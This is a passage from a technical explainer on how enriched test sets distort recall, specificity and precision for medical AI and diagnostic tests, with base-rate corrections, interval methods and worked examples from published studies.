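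Godau and colleagues recommend expected cost, which avoids both problems if the evaluator supplies the deployment base rate. For a yes-or-no flag it is $b(1-R)c_m + (1-b)Fc_f$, where $c_m$ is the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Setting the two costs is a clinical judgment. With equal costs of 1, expected cost is one minus the accuracy at the deployment base rate, so it has the same weakness as accuracy on rare conditions.

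F1, kappa and the Matthews coefficient are still usable if the evaluator recalculates them. Each is a function of $b$, $R$ and $F$. For F1 it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2bR}{bR + (1-b)F + b}$$

AUPRC needs the scores of individual cases, because the evaluator has to repeat the precision calculation at every threshold.

### A change of leader

The base rate can change which system looks best. On the full RARE25 set, IMSY had the highest AUPRC, at 0.822. At 1:100, UT led with a median of 0.532. UT came first on AUPRC in 58.0% of the resampling rounds, MEDAI in 40.2% and agaldran in 1.4%, which leaves at most 0.4% for IMSY. IMSY still led on AUROC and on precision at 90% recall.

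A likely reason is that the base rate changes which parts of the ranking most affect AUPRC. At 1:100, a threshold that flags 1% of the normal images produces as many false flags as there are cancers. Precision is therefore reasonably high only among the images with the highest scores, and AUPRC depends mostly on how many cancers a model puts there. At one cancer in eight images, cancers further down the ranking count for more. UT's model was probably better at the top of the ranking and IMSY's at catching the harder cancers lower down. Doctors who need 90% recall would prefer a model like IMSY's, so the organizers were right to rank the teams by precision at that recall.

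McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not generally better than AUROC for comparing models on rare conditions, though many machine-learning researchers prefer it. They also show that AUPRC can unduly favor improvements in subpopulations where positives are more common. This is a particular concern in an enriched set, because the evaluator may have created those subpopulations by oversampling. If most of the added cancers came from one hospital, AUPRC could favor the model that improved most at that hospital.

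### Flagging everything earns an F1 of 0.67

On a set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a system that flags every case has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67. At a base rate of $b$, its F1 is $2b/(1+b)$, which is about 0.02 when the base rate is 1%. An F1 of 0.65 on a balanced set is therefore no evidence that a system can tell positives from negatives.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, found many language models in this position. They tested 15 open-weight models on four sets of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each model read one note at a time and judged whether it contained a medical error. The notes came in pairs that differed in one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. Random guessing would get both notes in a pair right 25% of the time,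 and 13 of the 15 models did worse than that on average.

Their F1 scores looked moderate, with some reaching 0.80, but flagging every note in the Japanese set would give 0.78, because 190 of its 295 notes contain errors. On the largest English set, Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B had the three highest F1 scores. They flagged about 95% of the notes and got both notes right in only 4.5% to 5.9% of pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which Zhang and Beheshti ran for comparison, got both right in 42.3% of pairs on that set, but its F1 was only 0.66, below the 0.69 that flagging every note would give.

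"Worse than chance" needs some care, because a score below 25% can come from flagging too many notes. A system that flags 90% of notes at random gets both notes of a pair right 9% of the time. The two notes in a pair are also nearly identical, which pushes a model toward the same answer on both. Averaged over all the runs, 14 of the 15 models flagged notes with errors at least slightly more often than clean ones. The difference, recall minus the false-positive rate, was 1.4 points for Gemma 3-4B and 20.8 points for Qwen 3-32B, the model that most often got both notes right.

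Balanced accuracy would have shown the problem without any pairing. In 178 of the 240 runs, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy was no higher than 0.6. Even Qwen 3-32B had a recall of 69.4% and a false-positive rate of 48.6%. If 5% of notes contained an error, 7% of its flags would be right, so it would be little use in a hospital. All these models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, but the same calculation applies to any model.

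### Choosing the base rate

The base rate in the formula should be the share of positives among the cases that will reach the system, counted in the unit that triggers an alert. For the emergency-department software, that unit is a visit. An evaluator who kept a log of the source population already has this rate, which is 600 time-critical visits out of 60,000, or 1%. That rate would be too low for software that checks only patients a nurse has already marked as urgent, since those patients are more likely to have a time-critical condition.

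RARE25 counts images, not patients. An examination produces many images, so a false-positive rate of 27% per image means that most healthy patients would trigger at least one alert. If each examination produced ten images and false positives were independent between images, 96% of healthy patients would.

The base rate may also differ so much between groups that a single precision figure describes none of them. Mercaldo and colleagues give an example in which a positive test for Alzheimer's disease means carrying a particular gene variant, ApoE e4. In a study of 418 patients and 375 controls, the recall was 57.4% and the specificity 76.8%. The share of people with the disease ranges from 3% to 50% between the ages of 65 and 90, so precision ranges from 7% to 71%. A doctor would want the precision for the patient's age, because an average over all ages would be misleading for almost every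 patient.

If nobody has counted the positives, the base rate $b$ can be estimated from the share of cases the system flags in use. With recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, that share is $q = bR + (1-b)F$, so $b = (q-F)/(R-F)$. If the detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 288 cases in 10,000, the estimated base rate is 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, or 1%. But if the false-positive rate is really 2.5%, the estimate should have been 0.4%. The method works badly for rare conditions, because most flags are false and a small error in $F$ can outweigh the contribution of the real cases. It is safer to have an expert check a random sample of a few hundred cases, or more if the condition is rare.

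### Two corrections from medical studies

In *LLM evaluation for thyroid nodule assessment*, Dai, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested whether three language models could tell which thyroid nodules (lumps in the thyroid gland) were cancerous from written ultrasound descriptions. All the patients had undergone surgery, and 46 of their 101 nodules (45.5%) were malignant. To concentrate on difficult cases, Dai and colleagues then removed 38 benign nodules that every model had rated low-risk. That left 63 nodules, 73% of them malignant, whereas 5% to 15% of thyroid nodules are malignant in practice.

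Their main table gives recall and specificity for all 101 nodules. Putting those through the formula gives the following precision for the models when they used C-TIRADS, a Chinese guideline for grading thyroid nodules:

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Precision in the 101 nodules | At 5% | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 92.7% | 91% | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 70.9% | 73% | 15% | 27% | 37% |
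| GPT-o3-mini | 95.7% | 69.1% | 72% | 14% | 26% | 35% |

GPT-4o's precision is about 1.25 times DeepSeek-R1's in the test set, but more than 2.5 times DeepSeek-R1's at a base rate of 5%.

Dai and colleagues did their own correction and report an adjusted precision of 0.22 to 0.65 across models and guidelines, compared with 0.14 to 0.68 calculated from the main table. For DeepSeek-R1 with C-TIRADS, they report 0.24 at the low end and 0.514 at the high end. By the odds formula, both figures correspond to an $R/F$ of 6.0, but the recall and specificity in the main table give 3.3. Dai and colleagues must therefore have used a different recall or specificity for the adjusted figures. A reader who needs an adjusted precision should recalculate it from the table.

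The correction also depends on which set the specificity comes from. Dai and colleagues removed 38 nodules that every model had correctly cleared, which took away true negatives but no false alarms. GPT-o3-mini with C-TIRADS wrongly flagged 17 of the original 55 benign nodules, and those 17 are the only benign nodules left in the enriched set of 63, so its specificity there would be zero. Its precision would be 72% on both sets, although the base rate rose from 45.5% to 73%. Evaluators should not use specificity from such a set in the formula, because the selection depended on the models' own answers.

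Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a different difficulty in *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, because nobody knows the base rate exactly. They tested MendelScan, software that searches UK family doctors' records for patients who may have an undiagnosed rare disease. Several of them work for Mendelian, which makes the software. Its 42 algorithms cover 34 diseases, and the test set had 39,655 patients with one of these diseases and two million randomly chosen controls.

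Estimating precision required two million controls because the median algorithm has a specificity of 99.9966%, or about 68 false flags in that many records. With only 10,000 controls, most of the algorithms would have produced no false flags, and their precision could not have been estimated reliably.

Boardman-Pretty and colleagues corrected precision twice, once using the prevalence reported in published research and once using the share of patients in the database with a diagnostic code for the disease.

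| | Precision with published prevalence | Precision with coded prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the algorithms | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome | 35.3% | 10.2% |
| Williams syndrome | 42.0% | 10.7% |

Recall and specificity are the same in both columns, so the ratio of the odds is the ratio of the two base rates. The published prevalence must be about six times the coded one for Williams syndrome and about five times for Beckwith-Wiedemann. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues think the coded figures are probably too low, because many patients have no diagnosis or no code for it, but warn that the published figures are uncertain too.

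The right base rate for a tool that looks for undiagnosed patients is the share of people who have the disease but haven't been diagnosed, so neither of the base rates above is quite right. That share is roughly the published prevalence minus the diagnosed cases. If the coded cases are the only diagnosed ones, the precision for Williams syndrome would be about 38%.

The choice of prevalence can affect a decision. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues mention that the UK's health service uses symptoms with a precision of at least 3% as grounds for an urgent cancer referral. The median algorithm meets that threshold at only one of the two prevalences.

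### An interval for precision

A corrected precision has at least three sources of uncertainty: recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate. Mercaldo and colleagues worked out the standard interval for the first two, and *Confidence intervals for predictive values with an emphasis to case–control studies* (2007) is the published version. They work with the logarithm of the odds, because the odds formula then becomes a sum:

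$$\ln\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + \ln R - \ln F$$

Each estimate adds its own variance. With $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives in the test set, the variance of the left-hand side is

$$V = \frac{1-R}{R\,n_1} + \frac{1-F}{F\,n_0}$$

The evaluator calculates the log odds plus and minus $1.96\sqrt{V}$ and converts both results back into precision. In Mercaldo and colleagues' simulations, nominal 95% intervals built this way contained the true precision 95.4% of the time on average, compared with 93.3% for intervals calculated directly on precision. With small samples, up to 47% of the direct intervals also had an upper end above 100%.

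Suppose the emergency-department software catches 180 of 200 positives and wrongly flags 60 of 3,000 negatives. Recall contributes 0.0006 to $V$, and the false-positive rate contributes 0.0163. At a base rate of exactly 1%, precision is 31%, with an interval of 26% to 37%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 60 false positives. When false positives are rare, the false-positive term is close to one divided by their number, so that count is a quick guide to how good a precision estimate can be.

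This interval treats the base rate as known. If the evaluator estimated it from a separate random sample of $m$ cases, the calculation needs a third term, $1/(m\,b(1-b))$, which is close to one divided by the number of positives in that sample. *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials* develops intervals of this kind and tests them in simulations. If the 1% came from 20 positives in 2,000 visits, the third term is 0.0505, three times the sum of the other two, and the interval widens to 21% to 43%. Checking about 6,000 visits would make the third term as small as the one for false flags. The evaluator needs only the diagnoses for these visits, without running the system on them.

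In a nested case-control design, the positives and negatives in the test set come from a larger group that has already been counted. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* compared six ways of calculating the confidence interval for such studies. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, did slightly better than the others. All six gave intervals that were too narrow when the condition affected 20% of the group and the study had four controls per case. The design is useful mainly when the condition affects less than 10% of the group.

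The formula breaks down if there are no false flags, since $F$ is then zero and precision appears to be 100%. Mercaldo and colleagues adjust it by adding about 1.92 to each cell of the two-by-two table. Schaarschmidt's R function *BDtest* uses this version automatically when a cell is empty. With 180 of 200 positives caught and no false flags among 150 negatives, the adjusted precision at a 1% base rate is 42%. That figure depends mostly on the added 1.92, so it is more honest to give a lower limit. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 2%, and precision could be as low as 31%.

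Often the base rate is a range from the literature with no sample behind it, so no variance formula applies. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues give 95% intervals for precision on Williams syndrome of 35% to 49% with the published prevalence and 8% to 14% with the coded one. These intervals don't overlap because each treats its prevalence as exact. It is better to report the interval at both ends of the base-rate range. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 4 of 55 benign thyroid nodules, and the interval for its precision is 20% to 62% at a base rate of 5% and 45% to 85% at 15%. Its 91% precision in the test set is above both intervals.

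## Checking whether recall and specificity changed as well

The precision formulas assume that a system has the same recall and false-positive rate in the clinic as on the test set. The RARE25 organizers came close to guaranteeing this by resampling one collection of images. Most evaluators test on one group of patients and deploy on another. Recall and the false-positive rate can then change, because each is an average over patients who differ in how hard they are to classify.

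### Averages over easy and hard cases

Suppose a system finds 98% of advanced tumors and 70% of early ones. Its overall recall depends on how many of each it meets:

$$R = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + \dots$$

Here $R_k$ is the recall on one kind of positive case and $w_k$ is that kind's share of all the positives.

| Tumors | Recall | Share of positives in the test set | Share of positives in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
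| Advanced | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| Early | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall recall | | 92% | 78% |

The system misses 8% of the cancers in the test set and 22% in the clinic, although its recall for each kind of tumor is the same in both. An evaluator who collects confirmed cancers from a hospital archive could easily get the 80:20 mix, because advanced tumors are more likely to cause symptoms. Correcting for the base rate doesn't fix this. With a 2% false-positive rate and a 1% base rate, precision is 32% at the higher recall and 28% at the lower one, so someone tracking only precision would hardly notice the extra missed cancers.

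Specificity is also an average, taken over ordinary negatives and look-alikes. Suppose a system clears 99.5% of ordinary negatives and 92% of look-alikes, and look-alikes make up 10% of the negatives in the clinic. The table shows the results this system would get on three test sets, with precision calculated at a 1% base rate and 90% recall.

| Negatives in the test set | Specificity | False-positive rate | Precision |
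|---|---|---|---|
| No look-alikes | 99.5% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 10% look-alikes, as in the clinic | 98.75% | 1.25% | 42% |
| 50% look-alikes | 95.75% | 4.25% | 18% |

Here the error directly affects precision. The three specificities look similar, but the false-positive rates differ by a factor of eight. Specificity can vary widely in practice, as it did for the ALS detector from Martinez-Thompson and colleagues, where it ranged from 43% to 87%.

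### The spectrum effect

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, warning that a test can look better than it is if the sick and healthy people in a study cover too narrow a range. They thought that avoiding this and a few related errors might have prevented the early optimism and later disappointment over two tests, one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumors release into the blood, and the other a nitro-blue tetrazolium dye test for bacterial infection.

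Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain the mechanism using diseases defined by a cut-off. A person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, but every measurement has some error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L, someone whose true value is 7.1 has a 42% chance of testing below the cut-off, compared with 0.1% for someone at 8.5. Recall therefore depends on the share of sick people who are just above the cut-off, and specificity on the share of healthy people who are just below it.

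Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In the first, true values followed a single bell curve, so many people were close to the cut-off, and the test had 85% recall and 95% specificity. In the second, the values came from two separate groups, as they might if a study took its patients from a hospital and its controls from the community, and the test had 98% recall and 99% specificity. The ratio of recall to false positive rate, $R/F$, which determines precision at a given base rate, is 17 in the first population and 98 in the second.

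Their example of a family doctor shows why correcting for the base rate isn't enough. The doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have such an infection. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopedic clinic and found 97% recall and 97% specificity. Another covered the general population and found 72% recall and 92% specificity. Using the correct base rate of 10% both times, the doctor calculates a precision of 78% from the first report and 50% from the second.

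The direction of the error depends on how the evaluator enriched the set. Choosing obviously sick patients and obviously healthy ones makes both recall and specificity too high. Choosing people at high risk usually raises recall and lowers specificity, because more of the sick people are far past the cut-off and more of the healthy ones are close to it. If a developer took cases from a specialist clinic, it helps to check whether the negatives came from there too.

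### How much accuracy moves between studies

Reviewers who compare many studies often combine recall and specificity into one number, the diagnostic odds ratio:

$$\text{diagnostic odds ratio} = \frac{R/(1-R)}{F/(1-F)}$$

The diagnostic odds ratio compares the odds of a flag among the positives with the odds among the negatives. A test with 80% recall and 80% specificity has a ratio of 4 ÷ 0.25, or 16.

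Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) analyzed 184 studies of 218 tests in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*. Diagnostic odds ratios were 3.0 times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that compared a group of sick patients with a separate control group as those in studies of a clinical population. For the test with 80% recall and 80% specificity, a threefold increase would give an odds ratio of 48, which corresponds to about 87% on both measures.

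A further 487 accuracy studies, from 31 meta-analyses that Lijmer and colleagues had not used, give a less certain answer. Only five of them compared severe cases with healthy controls, and their odds ratios were 4.9 times as high as in the other studies, with an interval from 0.6 to 37. The inflation was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. Less extreme choices in selecting patients also mattered. Odds ratios were about 1.5 times as high in studies that did not enroll patients consecutively, and about half as high in studies that selected patients by referral for the test rather than by symptoms.

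Accuracy also varies with the base rate, even among studies that had no separate control group. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between the base rate and either recall or specificity. On average, specificity was 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of base rate. The most striking variation was in CT scans for blood clots in the lung, where estimated recall was 69% and specificity 97% in the study with the lowest base rate (25%), compared with 98% and 58% in the study with the highest (82%).

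The same pattern appears across 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses, again without case-control designs. In the quarter of studies with the highest base rates, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times those in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times. A test with 80% recall and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% recall and 81% specificity in the highest, so its false-positive rate would rise from 10% to about 19%.

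These figures probably reflect differences between the patients studied, not an effect of the base rate itself. Studies with a high base rate may have had a different kind of patient, perhaps because family doctors had already sent home the easy cases. Adding sick people to a sample doesn't change how the test handles each of them. An evaluator who raises the base rate by drawing extra positives at random from the same department therefore leaves recall and specificity unchanged, apart from chance, while one who takes the sample from a specialist hospital probably changes both.

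Reviews disagree about whether recall (also called sensitivity) or specificity is more likely to change. In the 23 meta-analyses, only specificity changed consistently with the base rate. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent effects of case-control design, patient demographics and disease severity, which were generally stronger for sensitivity. Evaluators should therefore check both. The differences can also be large for a single test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* mentions a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy (presumably measured as an odds ratio) was 14 times as high in studies of patients with symptoms as in the comparison studies.

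Developers of medical AI have often tested on an unrepresentative mix of cases. In *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (2023), Agarwal, Wood and colleagues read 5,734 papers in full and excluded 1,239 because the test set did not represent a clinic. To qualify, a set needed normal scans, scans with the condition of interest, and scans with at least one other condition. Many developers of detectors for bleeding in the skull left out the third group, so their tests can't show whether the detector mistakes a tumor for a bleed. Only 16 studies met all the review's criteria. Ten of them covered bleeds on CT scans, with a pooled recall and specificity of 90% each.

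### Chest X-rays and the patient's history

In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used patients' histories to measure how much a model's score depends on the case mix. They trained a standard image model on X-rays from a public US hospital collection and tested it on 20,770 others, all from patients who had been in the hospital before. They also trained text classifiers to estimate the probability that the next X-ray would show each of 13 findings, using only discharge summaries from earlier admissions. The summaries were fairly informative, with an AUROC of 0.712 for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest.

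With these probabilities, Wang and colleagues made three comparisons, each of which answers a different question.

They first sorted patients by predicted risk and scored the image model within each group, to see whether it separated sick from healthy patients equally well at every risk level. For most findings, it did worse among high-risk patients. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the AUROC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest predicted risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), it fell from 0.83 to 0.74. Splitting patients by whether their earlier notes mentioned the finding gave a similar result.

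In the second comparison, they reweighted the test set so that history no longer predicted the finding. They weighted each case by the overall share of cases with its label, divided by the share expected from that patient's history. About 3.5% of the X-rays in the collection show a pneumothorax, so a patient who had one despite a predicted risk of 1% counts 3.5 times, while a patient who had one with a predicted risk of 20% counts only 0.18 times. The overall base rate and spread of risk stay the same. The comparison tests how much of the AUROC comes from sick patients tending to have a worse history. The AUROC fell for all 13 findings, but usually not by much, and the drop was statistically significant for only six. The weights depend on the text classifiers' probabilities, which were comparatively accurate for those six findings.

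The third comparison paired each positive X-ray with a negative one from a patient with nearly the same predicted risk. Because positives were scarce, this kept almost all of them but discarded most of the negatives, leaving those from patients with histories similar to the positive patients'. AUROC fell significantly for every finding, including from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

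Which figure is more relevant depends on how the model is used. If a hospital runs it on everyone who gets an X-ray, most negatives will have unremarkable histories, and 0.879 is the better estimate for patients like those in the study. The matched figure, 0.722, is more relevant to a doctor who has read the notes, already suspects a pneumothorax, and wants to know what the model adds.

The matched negatives may be harder because the model uses signs of a patient's history in the image as a shortcut, which stops working once the histories match. Or high-risk patients without the finding may have X-rays that look more like positives, because of old scars or earlier operations. Wang and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. They also cite earlier work on easy positives, in which much of the apparent performance of pneumothorax detectors can come from patients who already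 have a chest drain and so are already being treated.

Their results also help to explain the pattern in the 6,909 studies. The model was worse at separating positive from negative cases among high-risk patients, but it gave these patients higher scores overall. With a single threshold, it therefore had higher recall and lower specificity among high-risk patients than among low-risk ones. A developer who enriches a set with high-risk patients and keeps the threshold fixed will see the same pattern, and may be pleased with the higher recall without noticing that the model separates positive from negative cases less well.

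### A trial that corrected for its own enrichment

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, planned for the problem before recruiting anyone. They tested IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a doctor reading the images, and the FDA authorized it partly based on this trial. Ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Anyone with more than mild retinopathy counted as a positive case.

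To get enough positives, the protocol allowed the trial to start recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through. A statistician who could not see the software's results or the eye gradings decided when to begin. This enrichment by a risk rule supplied 319 of the 819 people with complete results, and the other 500 are the natural part of the sample.

| | Ordinary recruitment | Enriched recruitment | Everyone |
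|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 97 | 101 | 198 |
| None or mild | 403 | 218 | 621 |
| Base rate | 19.4% | 31.7% | 24.2% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report a prevalence of 23.8% and call the sample representative. But 19.4% is probably the better base rate for estimating precision in a similar practice, since it excludes people the trial sought out because of their risk.

The software correctly cleared 556 of the 621 negatives, a specificity of 89.5%. To correct for the distortion expected from the risk rule, the protocol specified in advance a logistic regression with a term for enriched recruitment, which predicts specificity for people recruited without enrichment. The corrected specificity was 90.7% (interval 88.3% to 92.7%). If that is close to the actual specificity among the 403 ordinary negatives, the software cleared only about 87% of the 218 enriched ones. That would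 make sense, because the negatives include people with mild retinopathy, which is more likely with poor blood sugar control, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Abràmoff and colleagues did not correct recall in this way. They explain that the enrichment was meant to bring in more severe cases, so they did not treat the shift as an error. But a change in severity makes recall differ between a test set and a clinic, and doctors will quote the 87.2% figure. Readers can use the published counts to estimate how much severity could matter. The software caught 173 of the 198 positives overall, including 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy or retinal swelling threatened their sight. It therefore caught 136 of the other 160.

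| Positive cases | Tested | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight-threatening | 38 | 37 | 97% | 86% to 100% |
| Less severe | 160 | 136 | 85% | 79% to 90% |
| All | 198 | 173 | 87% | 82% to 91% |

Recall would be about 85% even in a practice with no sight-threatening cases, so the missing correction would change recall by at most two points, as long as this split captures the important differences in severity. The correction for specificity is also small. Precision is 73% in the trial and 69% with the corrected specificity and a base rate of 19.4%.

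The difference in recall between the trial and the laboratory is much larger. An almost identical version of the software had 97% recall on a laboratory data set, ten percentage points more than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several likely reasons. The trial's graders worked from stereo photographs, which show swelling and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images. Experienced photographers took the graders' photographs, while practice staff with four hours of training took the software's images. Recruiting patients as they came to the practice also reduced the spectrum effect. The trial can't show how much each reason contributed.

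### When the readers are people

A model with a fixed threshold gives an X-ray the same score however many cancers came before it, but a doctor's judgment may change. The usual worry is that people who rarely find what they are looking for become too ready to answer no, and that an enriched test, with a cancer every few images, removes this habit and makes them look better than they are in routine work. Many medical AI products only advise a doctor, so this effect could also change the product's measured benefit.

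Experiments on whether recall and specificity change have had mixed results. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, Littlefair changed what radiologists believed about the chest images they were reading. Their specificity was lower when the context suggested cancer patients than when it suggested people being screened for a visa. No other comparison between the contexts was significant. So expecting disease made the readers raise more false alarms, with no clear evidence that they also found more disease.

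In another experiment, 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Half of the X-rays were abnormal, but the radiologists received different information each time about how many were. Eye tracking showed significant differences in how they searched the images, but their ROC performance did not change significantly.

This null result does not rule out a change in recall or specificity, because AUROC measures how well a reader ranks cases, not where the reader sets the threshold for flagging them. For example, a reader's level of suspicion might follow one bell curve for healthy patients and another for sick ones, with the centers two standard deviations apart. If the reader flags everything above the midpoint, recall and specificity are both 84%. If the reader becomes more reluctant to flag cases and raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, recall drops to 69%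 and specificity rises to 93%. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases, even though the reader misses almost twice as many cancers at the higher threshold.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared radiologists' performance in the laboratory and the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists each scored an enriched set of mammograms from their own past clinical work, mixed with a second enriched set that was the same for everyone. They performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035) and differed less from one another in the clinic (P < 0.01). If enrichment simply made people better at finding cancer, they should have done better in the laboratory.

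If doctors perform worse in a laboratory study than at work, an AI product compared with them in that study will look better than it should. The evidence comes from only nine radiologists reading one kind of image, which is too little to justify subtracting a fixed amount from every reader study. Still, it suggests that laboratory studies don't always overstate doctors' performance. The direction of the bias probably depends on the task, on what the readers know about the case mix, and on whether they are rating images or making real decisions.

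Enrichment can also affect how much doctors trust an AI they work with. On a balanced set, 98% of the flags from the detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate are correct, and readers would soon learn to follow them. In a clinic with a 1% base rate, only 31% are correct, and readers would probably learn to dismiss many of them. The benefit measured in the enriched study then depends on a level of trust that would not last in the clinic. None of the three experiments above tested this.

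A reader study on enriched cases is therefore best suited to comparing doctors with and without the AI on the same images, with the same instructions. Much of the laboratory effect should cancel in that comparison, though some may remain if the AI changes how cautious the doctors are. Such a study gives poor estimates of the recall or specificity that doctors will have at work. Evaluators should record the actual decision (such as whether to call a patient back) as well as a rating, because a shift in the threshold can be missed if only ratings are recorded. They should also report what the readers knew about the share of positives. Measuring recall and specificity in practice requires a study in the clinic, which is still uncommon. Of the 16 brain-imaging studies included in the review by Agarwal and colleagues, four had placed the AI in a clinical pathway.

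### Checking a new test set

The easiest check is to report recall separately for each level of severity, as in the retinopathy table, alongside the number of positives at each level. The evaluator should choose the levels before seeing the results, and should do the same for other features that plausibly affect difficulty, such as age or hospital. Usher-Smith and colleagues suggest comparing subgroups with a chi-squared test, or with a logistic regression if there are several features or a continuous one. When the subgroups are small, a test that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

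Small subgroups are a particular problem when the clinic's most common cases are rare in the test set. If a test set has 200 cancers in the 80:20 mix, only 40 are early. If the system catches 28 of them, the confidence interval for recall on early tumors is 55% to 82%. In the clinic, where 70% of the cancers are early, overall recall could then be between about 68% and 87%, even if recall on advanced tumors is exactly 98%. If the evaluator had drawn 100 of each kind instead, the range would have narrowed to about 72% to 84%. It helps to oversample the kind of case that makes up most of the clinic's positives, particularly if the system often misses it.

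To combine the subgroups, the evaluator needs the clinic's own mix, perhaps from a cancer registry or a year of records. If nobody knows the mix, the evaluator can only give a range for overall recall, from the lowest subgroup's recall to the highest's, which is 70% to 98% in this example. That range is wide, but the single figure of 92% would be misleading.

The other main check is to run the system on a small natural sample. This works best for specificity, and the number of flags is informative even before anyone labels the cases. Suppose half the test set was look-alikes, the false-positive rate on it was 4.25%, and the system has 90% recall. At a 1% base rate, those numbers predict about 51 flags in 1,000 random cases. If the real false-positive rate is 1.25%, there will be about 21, give or take nine, which is easy to tell apart from 51. But the evaluator can't detect a change in recall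 from this count, because only about nine of the flags would be true positives in either case.

Even with correct labels, the natural sample is too small to measure recall directly, because its 1,000 cases include only about ten cancers. If recall has fallen from 92% to 78%, the system will miss three or more of the ten only 37% of the time, so most such samples would give no warning. But the evaluator can also check how many of the cancers are early. If seven of the ten are, the chance of seeing that many under the test set's 80:20 mix is less than one in 1,000. Such a result can show that the test set has the wrong mix, and the evaluator can then use a severity table to estimate the likely size of the error.

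## Reweighting an enriched sample to the population it was drawn from

A severity table corrects for one known difference between the test set and the clinic. If the evaluator drew the cases at random from a population of known size, a more general correction is available, because the log of the draw shows how many real cases each tested case stands for. That number is the sampling weight:

$$w_h = \frac{N_h}{n_h}$$

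Here $N_h$ is the number of cases in stratum $h$ and $n_h$ is the number the evaluator drew from it. In the emergency-department set planned earlier, time-critical visits have a weight of 3, visits with a worrying symptom 20, and all other visits 50.

Weighted scores add up weights where ordinary scores count cases. Let $W_{TP}$ be the total weight of the positives the system caught, $W_{FN}$ that of the positives it missed, $W_{FP}$ that of the false alarms and $W_{TN}$ that of the negatives it cleared. Then

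$$\text{recall} = \frac{W_{TP}}{W_{TP}+W_{FN}} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{W_{TN}}{W_{TN}+W_{FP}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{W_{TP}}{W_{TP}+W_{FP}}$$

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 records, and a simple rule marks 2,000 of them as high-risk. The evaluator draws 200 high-risk records, each with a weight of 10, and 400 low-risk records, each with a weight of 245.

| | High-risk sample | Low-risk sample | Cases counted | Cases weighted |
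|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives caught | 90 | 1 | 91 | 1,145 |
| Positives missed | 10 | 1 | 11 | 345 |
| False alarms | 20 | 8 | 28 | 2,160 |
| Negatives cleared | 80 | 390 | 470 | 96,350 |
| Recall | 90% | 50% | 89% | 77% |
| Specificity | 80% | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| Precision | 82% | 11% | 76% | 35% |

Recall falls because low-risk records hold about a third of the population's positives but only 2 of the 102 in the sample. Most of the fall in precision comes from the base rate, which is 17% in the sample and 1.5% in the hospital. But using the precision formula with the unweighted recall and specificity and a base rate of 1.5% would overstate the fall, giving 19% instead of 35%. This is because high-risk negatives set off a false alarm 20% of the time, and they are a fifth of the sample's negatives but only 1% of the hospital's.

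### Checks against a full population

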